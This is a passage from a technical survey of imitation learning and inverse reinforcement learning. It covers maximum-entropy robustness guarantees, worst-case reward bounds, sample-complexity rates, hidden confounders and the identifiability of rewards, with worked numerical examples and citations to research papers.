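None of these sets contains every reward on which the policy meets its guarantee. In the example with the expert, the policy $(0.768, 0.232)$ would have an expected reward of 0.304 if the actions had rewards 1 and −2, but this reward function violates the constraint. The constraint has the advantage that we can write it down before training, whereas the full set of rewards on which a policy does well depends on the policy.

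### Does a stronger penalty make the policy more robust?

Eysenbach and Levine concluded that a larger entropy bonus makes a policy robust to fewer reward functions. Brekelmans and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for KL penalties. The two results are compatible because doubling the entropy bonus also raises the return that the objective guarantees, and the policy achieves this higher return on fewer reward functions.

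With a KL penalty, the robust set does grow as the penalty gets stronger. For a very weak penalty, the constraint forbids any cut in reward to an action that the reference policy uses. For a very strong one, it permits any perturbation that does not reduce the reference policy's own average reward. The price of the larger set is a lower guarantee. These are the figures for the example with the expert:

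| Penalty strength $1/\beta$ | Best policy | Guaranteed return | Limit on cuts to the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004, 0.9996 | 0.770 | 0.011, 0.230 |
| 1 | 0.768, 0.232 | 0.159 | 0.105, 2.303 |
| 10 | 0.891, 0.109 | 0.105 | 1.054, 23.026 |

Suppose the true rewards for the actions are 0.5 and −0.5. The three policies then have expected rewards of −0.500, 0.268 and 0.391, so the strongest penalty does best. If the original estimate of 0 and 1 is right, the expected rewards are 1.000, 0.232 and 0.109, and the order reverses. Choosing a strong penalty means trusting the reference policy more than the estimated reward. This is often sensible in imitation learning, where the demonstrations are the main evidence about the reward. There is much less reason to do it when the reference policy is uniform.

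### Every policy is a maximum-entropy policy

Eysenbach and Levine also prove a converse. Take any set of rewards, and let $\pi^{\ast}$ be a policy with the best worst-case return over that set. Then $\pi^{\ast}$ is the maximum-entropy policy for the reward $r=\log\pi^{\ast}$. To see why, substitute this reward into the objective for a single state:

$$\sum_a\pi\log\pi^{\ast}+H(\pi)=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^{\ast}).$$

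This is at most zero, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^{\ast}$.

The proof never uses the assumption that $\pi^{\ast}$ is robust. Any policy, even a reckless one, is the maximum-entropy policy for the reward given by its own log-probabilities. So solving a maximum-entropy problem is no evidence that a policy hedges against anything that matters. To judge whether it does, we need to know whether the reward came from somewhere other than the policy, and whether the robust set around that reward contains plausible alternatives.

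The theorem is also of little help in finding a robust policy. Suppose that two actions pay either 3 and 0 or 0 and 1. The robust policy takes the first action with probability $1/4$ and earns 0.75 on average in both cases. The matching reward is $\log\tfrac14=-1.386$ for the first action and $\log\tfrac34=-0.288$ for the second, but we had to know the robust policy to write this reward down. Eysenbach and Levine concede that finding it still requires robust optimisation.

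They therefore propose an approximation that searches for a reward whose robust set contains all the rewards of interest and that makes the maximum-entropy objective as large as possible. In this example, it gives a policy of about $(0.40, 0.60)$ with a worst return of 0.60. On ten random problems with five actions and five possible rewards, it achieved 91% of the best worst-case return on average, compared with 60% for a uniform policy.

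Randomness can also be useful when the agent is simply uncertain and no adversary is choosing the worst case. Eysenbach and Levine consider an agent that repeatedly guesses a hidden target, using the same policy each time, until it succeeds. The expected number of attempts is lowest when the agent chooses each option in proportion to $\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the option is the target. If the two options have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the agent should choose them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, which takes 1.6 attempts on average. Matching the original probabilities takes 2 attempts on average, and always choosing the likelier option never succeeds if the target is the other one. The square-root policy is again a maximum-entropy policy, for the reward $\tfrac12\log p$.

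### Changes in the dynamics

So far, the adversary has changed only the reward for each state-action pair, which leaves the learner's occupancy measure the same. If the environment changes, the occupancy measure changes too, and the guarantee no longer applies. In the two-state example, the regularised policy is guaranteed to receive at least 0.366 under the original reward, but it receives 0 if the way from A to B is blocked.

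Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, address this case too. Replacing the transition probabilities $p$ with $\tilde p$ multiplies the probability of each trajectory by a product of ratios $\tilde p/p$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and $\log(p/\tilde p)$ then acts like a perturbation of the reward. The argument requires a positive reward and yields a guarantee only for an agent trained on a different, more pessimistic one. For a task of $T$ steps this is

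$$\bar r=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+H[s'|s,a],$$

where the last term is the entropy of the next state. They state plainly that maximum-entropy training is not robust in this sense for the reward it is trained on. Computing $\bar r$ also requires some knowledge of the dynamics, unless the randomness is the same everywhere.

Their bound needs a correction. Let $J$ be the maximum-entropy objective for $\bar r$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the adversary's budget, which limits the sum over steps of $\log\sum_{a',s'}p/\tilde p$, averaged over the learner's trajectories. The theorem gives a lower bound of $Te^{J}$ on the return. Consider a single step that always pays 1, with two actions and two next states, all equally likely. Then $J=\log4$, so the bound is 4, although every policy earns exactly 1. The steps of their proof support the bound $Te^{J-\varepsilon}$ instead. In this example, even unchanged dynamics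 require a budget of $\log4$, because the four ratios are each 1 and sum to 4. With that budget, the corrected bound equals the actual return of 1. Their 2021 theorem on rewards has a similar error, since its equality holds only when the budget is zero.

The correction weakens one of their practical conclusions. They show that the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy, and infer that a larger entropy bonus protects against more changes in the dynamics. But a larger budget also lowers the corrected guarantee. Many of their control experiments test robustness to changes in the dynamics, such as moved obstacles or different masses, so they are only indirect evidence of robustness to wrong rewards. An imitation method that trains on a discriminator's output has no guarantee of this kind for the original reward, because that output is not $\bar r$.

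## What the worst-case reading guarantees about an unknown reward

In most imitation problems, some reward matters, such as a passenger's safety and comfort, but nobody has written it down. For this unknown reward, the game against a worst-case reward guarantees a lower bound on the learner's return and an upper bound on the imitation gap.

### A floor and a ceiling

Let $r$ be the true reward, whatever it is. The Fenchel-Young inequality, applied to $-R$ with slope $-r$, gives the floor:

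$$\langle r,\mu\rangle \;\ge\; R(\mu) - (-R)^{\ast}(-r).$$

The learner earns at least the value of its objective minus the adversary's penalty for $r$. For rewards in the robust set this penalty is at most zero, so the objective's value is itself a floor. If $R(\mu)=-D(\mu,\mu_E)$, subtracting both sides from the expert's return gives the ceiling derived earlier:

$$\langle r,\mu_E\rangle-\langle r,\mu\rangle \;\le\; D(\mu,\mu_E)+c(r).$$

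For a pure distance to the expert, the two inequalities contain the same information. They contain different information when the objective also includes an estimated reward. In the earlier example, the expert chose two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the estimated rewards were 0 and 1, and the regularised policy $(0.768, 0.232)$ had a guaranteed return of 0.159. Its robust set includes the rewards 10 and −1.3, under which the learner's return is 7.38, far above the floor, while the expert's is 8.87. If both actions instead have reward −5, the gap is zero but the learner's return is still −5, so a ceiling on the gap is useful only if the expert does well. A floor on the return is useful only if it is high enough to be acceptable.

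### Choosing the scale of the reward

The bound also holds for every positive multiple of the true reward. Multiplying $r$ by $\lambda>0$ multiplies the gap by $\lambda$ but changes the penalty by a different factor, so we can pick the $\lambda$ that gives the tightest bound. The learner's policy does not depend on this choice.

For the KL divergence, defined on probability distributions only, the charge is $\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[e^{-(r-\bar r)}]$, where $\bar r$ is the expert's average reward. Applying the ceiling to $\lambda r$ and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

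$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\mu_E)}{\lambda}+\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[e^{-\lambda(r-\bar r)}\big]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\mu_E)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda w^2}{8}.$$

The last step is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for a quantity that varies within a range of width $w$. The right side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{8\,\mathrm{KL}}/w$, where the two terms are equal and

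$$\text{gap}\;\le\; w\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\mu_E)/2}.$$

The same bound holds with the arguments of the KL divergence reversed.

For chi-squared the charge is a quarter of the expert's average squared reward. Subtracting $\bar r$ from every reward leaves the gap unchanged and turns that average into a variance. The bound is then $\chi^2/\lambda+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mu_E}(r)/4$, and the best $\lambda$ gives

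$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu,\mu_E)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mu_E}(r)}.$$

If the KL divergence is 0.02 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$ per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted total is 100 times the weighted average, so the learner can lose up to 10 out of a possible 100. This bound is nearly tight. An expert that earns 1 on half of its steps and a learner that earns 1 on 40% of its steps have a divergence of 0.0201 and a gap of exactly 0.1. Because the bound scales with the square root of the divergence, cutting the possible loss from 10 to 1 requires a divergence 100 times smaller.

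The chi-squared bound is tighter when the expert's reward seldom varies. If the expert earns 1 on 99% of its steps and the learner on 98%, with 0 otherwise, the gap in average reward is 0.01. The KL bound allows a gap of 0.044, while the chi-squared bound gives exactly 0.01. However, a disaster that the expert always avoids adds nothing to the variance of the expert's reward. The chi-squared bound protects against such a disaster only because chi-squared becomes infinite if the learner ever does something the expert never does.

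### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave a guarantee for an unknown reward before the duality theorem was proved. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features of the state. For a driver, the features might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The weights are unknown, but their absolute values sum to at most one. A policy's return is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, where each feature expectation is the expected discounted total of that feature. If the learner's feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's in Euclidean distance, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for every permitted choice of weights.

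Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. It trains a new policy on the reward those weights define, adds it to the collection, and stops when the margin falls below $\varepsilon$. A suitable random mixture of the collected policies then meets the guarantee. Abbeel and Ng emphasise that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward and that the guarantee does not require it to.

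In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that this guarantee has two sides. A learner that matches a mediocre expert's features does almost as well as the expert and also almost as badly. They assumed in addition that the designer knows the sign of each feature's effect, so that all weights $w$ are non-negative and sum to one. The learner then solves

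$$v^{\ast}=\max_{\psi}\min_{w}\;\big[w\cdot\phi(\psi)-w\cdot\phi_E\big],$$

where $\psi$ is a mixture of policies, $\phi(\psi)$ its feature expectations and $\phi_E$ the expert's. The value $v^{\ast}$ is never negative. By the minimax theorem the adversary can commit to its weights first, and some policy is optimal for those weights, so the learner can do at least as well as the expert.

The value can also be positive. Suppose the expert averages 0.5 and 0.6 per step on two desirable features. The learner has one policy that averages 0.9 and 0.5, another that averages 0.4 and 0.9, and an idle one that scores 0 on both. To match the expert, the learner would have to copy its idleness. In the game's solution, the learner instead runs the first policy in 4/9 of episodes and the second in 5/9. This gives averages of 0.622 and 0.722, so the learner beats the expert by 0.122 whatever the weights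 are.

The adversary cannot choose the zero reward here, because the weights must sum to one. The advantage therefore comes entirely from what the designer knows about the reward. If the true reward is the negative of the second feature, the same learner does 0.122 worse than the expert. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* makes the opposite assumption, that the reward class contains the negative of each of its members. The worst-case gap over such a class is zero only if the learner earns exactly what the expert earns under every reward in the class.

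To solve their game, Syed and Schapire assign a weight to each feature. In each round, they train a policy for the current weights, then shift weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert. The number of rounds grows as $\log k$, compared with $k\log k$ for the earlier algorithm. If there is no expert, they set $\phi_E$ to zero and run the same procedure, which then maximises a lower bound on return instead of minimising an upper bound on the gap.

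### Matching action values instead of rewards

The expectation of a function is also called a moment, and feature expectations are moments. In 2021, Swamy and colleagues proposed a general framework in which the learner matches moments of rewards or of action values. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, develop the version with action values, which starts from an exact formula for the gap:

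$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\sum_s\mu(s)\sum_a\big(\pi_E(a|s)-\pi(a|s)\big)\,Q_E(s,a).$$

Here $Q_E(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert. In the first two-state example, with a reward of 1 for each step in B, $Q_E$ in state A is 1/3 for staying and 1 for moving. A learner that always stays in A has a gap of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac12\cdot1-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$, which is the expert's whole return.

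Since $Q_E$ is unknown, the adversary chooses a candidate for it from a class of functions. If the class contains the true $Q_E$, the largest value the adversary can reach is an upper bound on the gap. Keeping this bound small can be much easier than matching the expert's action probabilities, because the learner need not copy the expert's choice between two actions if every function in the class gives them the same value.

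The drawback is that the formula uses the states the learner visits, so somebody has to report what the expert would do there. Viano and colleagues prove that this cannot be avoided in general. If all we know is that the class contains $Q_E$, any method that uses only recorded demonstrations needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's policy class. By querying the expert, their method reaches a gap of $\varepsilon$ after a number of queries that grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$ and does not depend on how complex the expert's policy is. In their tests it beat behavioural cloning and DAgger, an older method that also asks the expert for actions. The advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

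### When the true reward lies outside the class

All these guarantees assume that the adversary could have chosen the true reward. Suppose instead that the true reward differs from some reward in the class by at most $\eta$ on every step. The difference can raise the expert's average by up to $\eta$ and lower the learner's by as much, so the bound on the learner's shortfall rises by $2\eta$ per step, or $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Syed and Schapire's theorem includes exactly this term, and Abbeel and Ng state a similar loss.

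The loss grows gradually, but it can be large. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.05 per step allows a total loss of 10, the same as a KL divergence of 0.02 allows. More demonstrations do not reduce this loss. In the two-feature example, the guaranteed advantage of 0.122 disappears once $\eta$ reaches 0.061.

A sharper version of the argument multiplies $2\eta$ by the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures, which lies between 0 and 1. So a learner that stays close to the expert in every respect loses little from features that the designer forgot. Matching only a few chosen features doesn't give this protection. For example, a car can match the expert's average speed and lane position and still pass much closer to cyclists than the expert does.

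An f-divergence avoids the problem because the adversary can express any bounded reward, at least after rescaling. The problem returns when the adversary is a discriminator network, which can express only a limited class of rewards.

### Finitely many demonstrations

The learner does not know $\mu_E$, only the average over its demonstrations, $\hat\mu_E$. We can split the imitation gap accordingly:

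$$\langle r,\mu_E-\mu\rangle=\langle r,\hat\mu_E-\mu\rangle+\langle r,\mu_E-\hat\mu_E\rangle.$$

The last term is the error in estimating a single average, the expert's return under one reward fixed before data collection. If the expert's per-step return always lies between 0 and 1, then with 1,000 independent trajectories this term is at most 0.039 with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states or the number of rewards the adversary may choose from.

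The other term is harder to control. It is bounded by the distance from the learner to the sample, but the learner may be unable to get close to the sample under every reward at once. Suppose the expert divides its time equally among 10,000 state-action pairs and the data contain 100 of them. Even the expert's own occupancy measure then has a total variation distance of 0.99 from the sample. For rewards between 0 and 1, a bound of 0.99 is almost useless because the difference can't exceed 1 anyway. Narrowing the reward class solves this problem but makes the true reward more likely to lie outside the class.

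Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound for a learner that knows the environment and minimises its worst-case gap to the sample, minus an entropy bonus of strength $\beta$. Let $\Delta_n$ be the largest sampling error in the expert's return under any reward in the class, and let $\Delta_H$ be the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies. If the class contains the true reward,

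$$\text{gap}\;\le\;2\Delta_n+\beta\,\Delta_H.$$

The proof compares the learner with the expert's policy. Even under its worst-case reward, the expert's policy differs from the sample in return by at most $\Delta_n$. The learner's policy scores at least as well as the expert's on the regularised objective, so its worst gap to the sample is at most $\Delta_n+\beta\Delta_H$. Replacing the sample with the true expert adds another $\Delta_n$ to this bound. For an episode of 100 steps with two actions, $\Delta_H$ is at most $100\log2\approx69$, so an entropy bonus with $\beta=0.01$ could lower total return by up to 0.69.

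For rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, $\Delta_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ trajectories. Errors don't compound, because the learner plans in the known environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result of Simchowitz and colleagues in which the worst-case error of cloning and similar methods grows exponentially with the length of the task. The guarantee requires knowing the environment, and Viano and colleagues show that when the learner starts without that knowledge, having the true reward in the class is not enough in general.

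### Fast rates and what they measure

Two results from 2026 replace $1/\sqrt n$ with $1/n$, though neither does so for the imitation gap itself.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem concerns the same entropy-regularised game with $d$ linear features. It measures error by the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole trajectories, and shows that the excess over the smallest divergence any reward in the class could achieve shrinks like $1/n$. The theorem requires bounded features, a minimum number of demonstrations, and that no two sets of weights lead to the same behaviour. It does not require the class to explain the expert perfectly or the expert to visit every state.

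The rate is faster because the loss is flat at its minimum. The sample averages of the features are off by about $1/\sqrt n$, which moves the estimated weights by a similar amount, but the loss rises only with the square of that error, which is about $1/n$. If the class does explain the expert and the dynamics are deterministic, the method coincides with maximum likelihood, and in large samples the expected divergence is about $d/(2n)$.

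With 10 features and 1,000 trajectories, that is 0.005. The bound derived above, applied to whole trajectories, then limits the gap to 5% of the range of total return. With 100 times as many trajectories, the divergence is 100 times smaller, but the limit on the gap is only ten times smaller, at 0.5%, because it scales with the square root of the divergence.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gives a finer conversion, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restate. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

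$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{V\,h^2}+B\,h^2,$$

where $h^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between trajectories (never more than their KL divergence), $B$ is the largest possible total reward, and $V$ measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its return. Like the chi-squared bound, this contains the square root of a distance times a variance. A deterministic expert makes no random choices, so $V=0$ and the gap shrinks as fast as the squared distance. This is how behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss reaches a gap of order $1/n$ for deterministic experts. The entropy-regularised game cannot simply borrow the argument. With bounded rewards and finitely many actions, its policies give every action some probability, so they never reproduce a deterministic expert exactly and part of the divergence remains.

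The other fast rate, the $1/N+1/K$ of Zhou and colleagues for $N$ demonstrations and $K$ practice episodes, applies to the duality gap $\varepsilon$ of their regularised game and not to the ordinary imitation gap. We can work out the difference. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of their quadratic penalty on rewards, $\tau$ the strength of their KL penalty on the policy, and $T$ the number of steps in an episode. If the learner copied the expert exactly, the regularised objective would be at most zero for every reward. The learner's worst value is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, and removing the penalties gives

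$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\varepsilon+\tfrac12\alpha T+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}_E,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_E$ is the expert's total divergence from the reference policy over an episode. With fixed penalties, the last two terms don't shrink as data accumulate. Weakening the penalties shrinks them but raises $\varepsilon$, whose bound contains terms proportional to $1/(\alpha N)$, $1/(\alpha K)$ and $1/(\tau K)$. The best compromise makes the ordinary gap shrink like $1/\sqrt N+1/\sqrt K$, which is the usual slow rate.

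*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) analyses the ordinary gap for a method that learns a model of the environment. The table shows how the data requirements grow as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, omitting all other factors.

| Method | Error that it bounds | Expert | Demonstrations | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
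| Log-loss cloning | Imitation gap | Deterministic | $1/\varepsilon$ | None |
| Log-loss cloning | Imitation gap | Any | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | None |
| Model-based adversarial | Imitation gap | Any | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Min-max inverse reinforcement learning | Excess trajectory KL | Any | $1/\varepsilon$ | None (known environment) |
| Dually regularised adversarial | Regularised gap | Any | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ |

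The last two rows look better than cloning only because they count a different error. Converted to the imitation gap, both need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, the same as cloning with a stochastic expert. Known lower bounds show that no method can improve on this for general policy classes. (Zhou and colleagues mention one exception: in small finite environments, an older method achieves an expected gap of order $1/N$ even with stochastic experts.)

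The reward-based methods can still do better on the factors that the table leaves out. The requirement for cloning grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, while the requirement for the model-based method grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. A simple reward can produce a complicated policy. For example, a few rules about safe distances can lead to intricate driving. Cloning is the better choice when the policy is simple and no reward in the class would produce it.

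### Causes that the learner cannot see

More data cannot restore a guarantee if the expert reacted to something the recordings omit. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example with drone footage of a motorway. The car in front brakes half of the time. The driver behind accelerates when that car's brake light is off and holds back when it is on, and always keeps a good distance, which earns a reward of $\alpha>0$. The footage shows the driver's actions and the distance but not the light.

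A learner that copies the recorded behaviour accelerates at random half of the time. Its occupancy measure over recorded pairs matches the expert's exactly, so the ceiling on its shortfall from the expert is zero for any reward on those pairs. But it earns only $\alpha/2$, because half of its choices are wrong. The ceiling fails because the derivation assumed that a state-action pair has the same average reward whoever is acting. In the footage, each action earns $\alpha$ on average because the driver chose it only when it was right, while for a learner that cannot see the light, each earns $\alpha/2$.

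Inverse reinforcement learning from the same footage does no better. Every policy appears to earn $\alpha$, so the computed gap is zero and any policy solves the game. Practising on the road would reveal the shortfall but could not remove it, because every policy that ignores the light earns $\alpha/2$.

Bareinboim and colleagues propose a causal version of the game for cases where the hidden causes do less damage. The adversary's reward depends on recorded outcomes, such as the distance, and the learner needs a causal diagram that shows which variables affect which others and where hidden causes may act. The learner then tests each action. An action passes if some set of observed inputs blocks every non-causal connection between it and the outcomes, or if it no longer affects the outcomes once the later actions follow their new policies.

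If every action passes, cloning the expert's action probabilities given those inputs reproduces the expert's distribution of outcomes. Once the learner removes all unnecessary inputs, it can also compute from the recordings what outcomes any other policy with the same inputs would produce, so it can solve the game without practising. Cloning has a gap of zero under every reward, so the best worst-case gap is zero or negative, and the solution is no worse than the expert under any reward in the class.

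As in Syed and Schapire's game, the learner can outperform the expert if it is given some information about the reward. In an example without hidden causes, an expert driver who should always accelerate does so only 90% of the time and earns $0.9\alpha$. A learner given only that $\alpha$ is positive always accelerates and earns $\alpha$. Ho and Ermon's duality result also holds with distributions of outcomes in place of occupancy measures, so GAIL's classifier compares outcomes.

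Under some diagrams, the learner should ignore some of what it observes. Bareinboim and colleagues sampled 10,000 random environments for each of four diagrams and cloned the expert with different inputs. In the three diagrams where imitation was possible, the inputs chosen by the causal test gave average gaps of 0.04% to 0.05%. Using everything observed gave average gaps of up to 0.26%, and using only the observed direct causes of the expert's actions gave up to 0.27%. These differences are small, but they are averages, and the motorway example shows that the gap can be much larger in a single environment.

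In a further simulation, the causal game outperformed the expert, causal cloning matched the expert, and ordinary cloning and ordinary GAIL did worse than the expert. The causal game had the extra information that the reward rises with two of the five outcomes. But the reward as printed is the exclusive-or of all five, which does not consistently rise with any of them, so the result is weak evidence that this information helps.

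All of this depends on the diagram being correct, and the recordings alone are not enough to establish that. If no choice of inputs passes the test, even when each action may use everything observed before it, then for every way of cloning the expert there is an environment that fits the diagram and in which the clone does worse than the expert.

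## Other accounts of what imitation learning optimises

Researchers usually write that an imitation learner minimises a distance to the expert, infers the expert's reward, makes the demonstrations likely, or predicts what the expert will do. They seldom mention a worst-case reward, though their accounts often lead to the same policy as optimising against one. The accounts differ in what the reward means, and therefore in what should happen when the environment changes or the expert makes mistakes.

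### Minimising a distance

On this account the learner's only aim is to behave like the expert, and any reward is a device for getting there. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, wrote the main methods in this form:

| Method | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E,\pi)$, averaged over the expert's states |
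| DAgger | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E,\pi)$, averaged over states gathered in all rounds so far |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | $\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\mu_E)$ |
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon divergence, minus an entropy bonus |
| FAIRL (their variant) | $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_E,\mu)$ |

Cloning differs from the adversarial methods in that it ignores which states the learner visits and uses the KL divergence in the other direction. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested both differences on simulated robots and concluded that matching the expert's states accounts for most of the adversarial methods' advantage.

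For distances that are convex in $\mu$, the distance account and the worst-case reading are mathematically equivalent. Ghasemipour and colleagues placed every f-divergence in Ho and Ermon's framework by choosing the cost regulariser $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[f^{\ast}(\kappa)-\kappa]$. With $\kappa=-r'$, this is the charge derived earlier for f-divergences. The two accounts have the same optimum, but the distance account involves no claim about rewards.

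Leaving reward out of the account can be an advantage. Ghasemipour and colleagues also taught simulated arms to push objects by specifying by hand how often each state should occur, with no expert and no reward. Someone who wants a simulated driver to resemble human drivers may value the resemblance for its own sake. But if the learner is supposed to perform well, the usual reason for wanting a small distance is its effect on reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a policy with an occupancy measure close to the expert's will receive a similar long-term reward. The upper bound on the imitation gap makes this argument precise.

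The choice of distance makes no difference if the learner can copy the expert exactly, but it matters a great deal if the learner cannot. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an expert who steers around a tree, going left half of the time and right the other half. The paper's learner can only produce a bell-shaped spread of directions around some average. For a numerical example, suppose a learner has just two policies, one that always goes left and one that goes left, straight on and right equally often.

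| Distance | Always left | All three equally |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\mu_E)$ | 0.693 | infinite |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_E,\mu)$ | infinite | 0.405 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.432 | 0.265 |

The policy that never hits the tree scores better only under the first distance, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\mu_E)$. Ke and colleagues therefore recommend this distance when learning any one of the expert's habits is enough. The table reflects the limits on the adversary, which can lower the reward for hitting the tree without limit under $\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\mu_E)$, but no further than $-1$ and $-\log 2$ respectively under the other two distances.

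The game also specifies which reward to train on, whereas a distance alone does not. Ghasemipour and colleagues could not use their general method for $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_E,\mu)$, so for FAIRL they designed the reward $-\tfrac{\mu_E}{\mu}\log\tfrac{\mu_E}{\mu}$, whose average over the learner's steps is minus the divergence. Suppose that the expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the learner chooses each with probability 0.5. This reward is $-0.471$ for the first action and $0.306$ for the second. Its average is $-0.082$, as intended, but it favours the action that the learner already takes too often. A learner that improves its policy while treating this reward as fixed will initially move away from the expert. The worst-case reward, $\mu_E/\mu-1$, is $0.4$ for the first action and $-0.4$ for the second, so it favours the action that the learner takes too rarely.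 The experiments with FAIRL are therefore a poor test of whether the direction of the KL divergence matters.

### Inferring the expert's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to find the reward that the expert was pursuing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain that a copy of the expert's behaviour is enough if conditions stay the same, but we need to know the reward to predict what the expert would do under different conditions. Economists make the same point about policy reforms, since people change how they make decisions when policies change.

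Without an entropy term, inverse reinforcement learning has a trivial solution, because a constant reward makes every expert optimal. Ziebart's maximum causal entropy methods, developed around 2010, assume that the expert maximises return plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its policy. The expert's policy is then $\pi_E=e^{(Q-V)/\lambda}$, and a constant reward makes an expert optimal only if it acts uniformly at random. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to any strongly convex policy regulariser.

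Even a perfectly known policy leaves the reward undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that if $\pi_E$ gives every action positive probability, the rewards that explain it are exactly

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_E(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a],$$

where $v$ is any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives a different reward, and $v$ turns out to be the expert's value function under that reward. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries, the policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ remain free.

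Take the earlier environment with states A and B and $\gamma=1/2$, and an expert that tosses a fair coin at every step. With $\lambda=1$, these two rewards explain it equally well:

| Pair | $v=0$ everywhere | $v(A)=0$, $v(B)=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| A, move | −0.693 | −1.193 |
| B, stay | −0.693 | −0.193 |
| B, move | −0.693 | 0.307 |

Under the first reward, the expert is indifferent to everything. Under the second, it likes being in B but dislikes moving there, and these cancel out. If the expert stopped caring about the future ($\gamma=0$), it would still toss a fair coin under the first reward, but would stay in A 62% of the time under the second. Observing the expert at both discount factors would therefore distinguish the rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that observations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine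 the reward up to a constant.

The regulariser creates a second ambiguity. If an expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and maximises reward plus ordinary entropy, the actions' rewards differ by $\log 9=2.197$. If the bonus is instead $1-\sum_a\pi(a)^2$, a member of the Tsallis family that Jeon and colleagues consider, they differ by 1.6. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles either figure. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out a worse case, an expert that takes the best action except for random slips at a fixed rate. Its behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much.

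When several rewards explain an expert's behaviour equally well, statisticians can still estimate one if they first specify which. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one of these rewards and bounds the error in estimating it. This makes the target explicit, but the rule is a convention and doesn't show that the expert was optimising the selected reward.

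The worst-case reward $r^{\ast}$ need not be an estimate of the expert's goals. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, the demonstrations determine the term $\lambda\log\pi_E$ but leave the rest, $v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$, unconstrained. This second part is the form $r_V$, which the worst-case reward can take whenever the adversary's penalty is increasing and the learner has no entropy bonus. So $r^{\ast}$ can consist entirely of the part of a reward that the demonstrations do not determine.

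For example, if the expert is realisable, the zero reward is optimal for the adversary whatever the expert wanted. In the earlier case where the coin-tossing expert could start in either state, $r^{\ast}$ was much higher for moving out of B than out of A, only because the learner had to start in A. The expert showed no preference between the two moves. The difference in $r^{\ast}$ would also change if the designer chose a different distance, and the expert's goals cannot depend on that choice.

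Both accounts describe a game between a learner and a reward, but they interpret the adversary's choice of reward differently. Reward inference treats it as a hypothesis about the expert, to be used in new environments, while the worst-case reading treats it as a test that the learner must pass in the current one. The two accounts overlap when the entropy bonus stays with the learner, because the reward at the solution then carries information about $\log\pi_E$.

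### Maximising the likelihood

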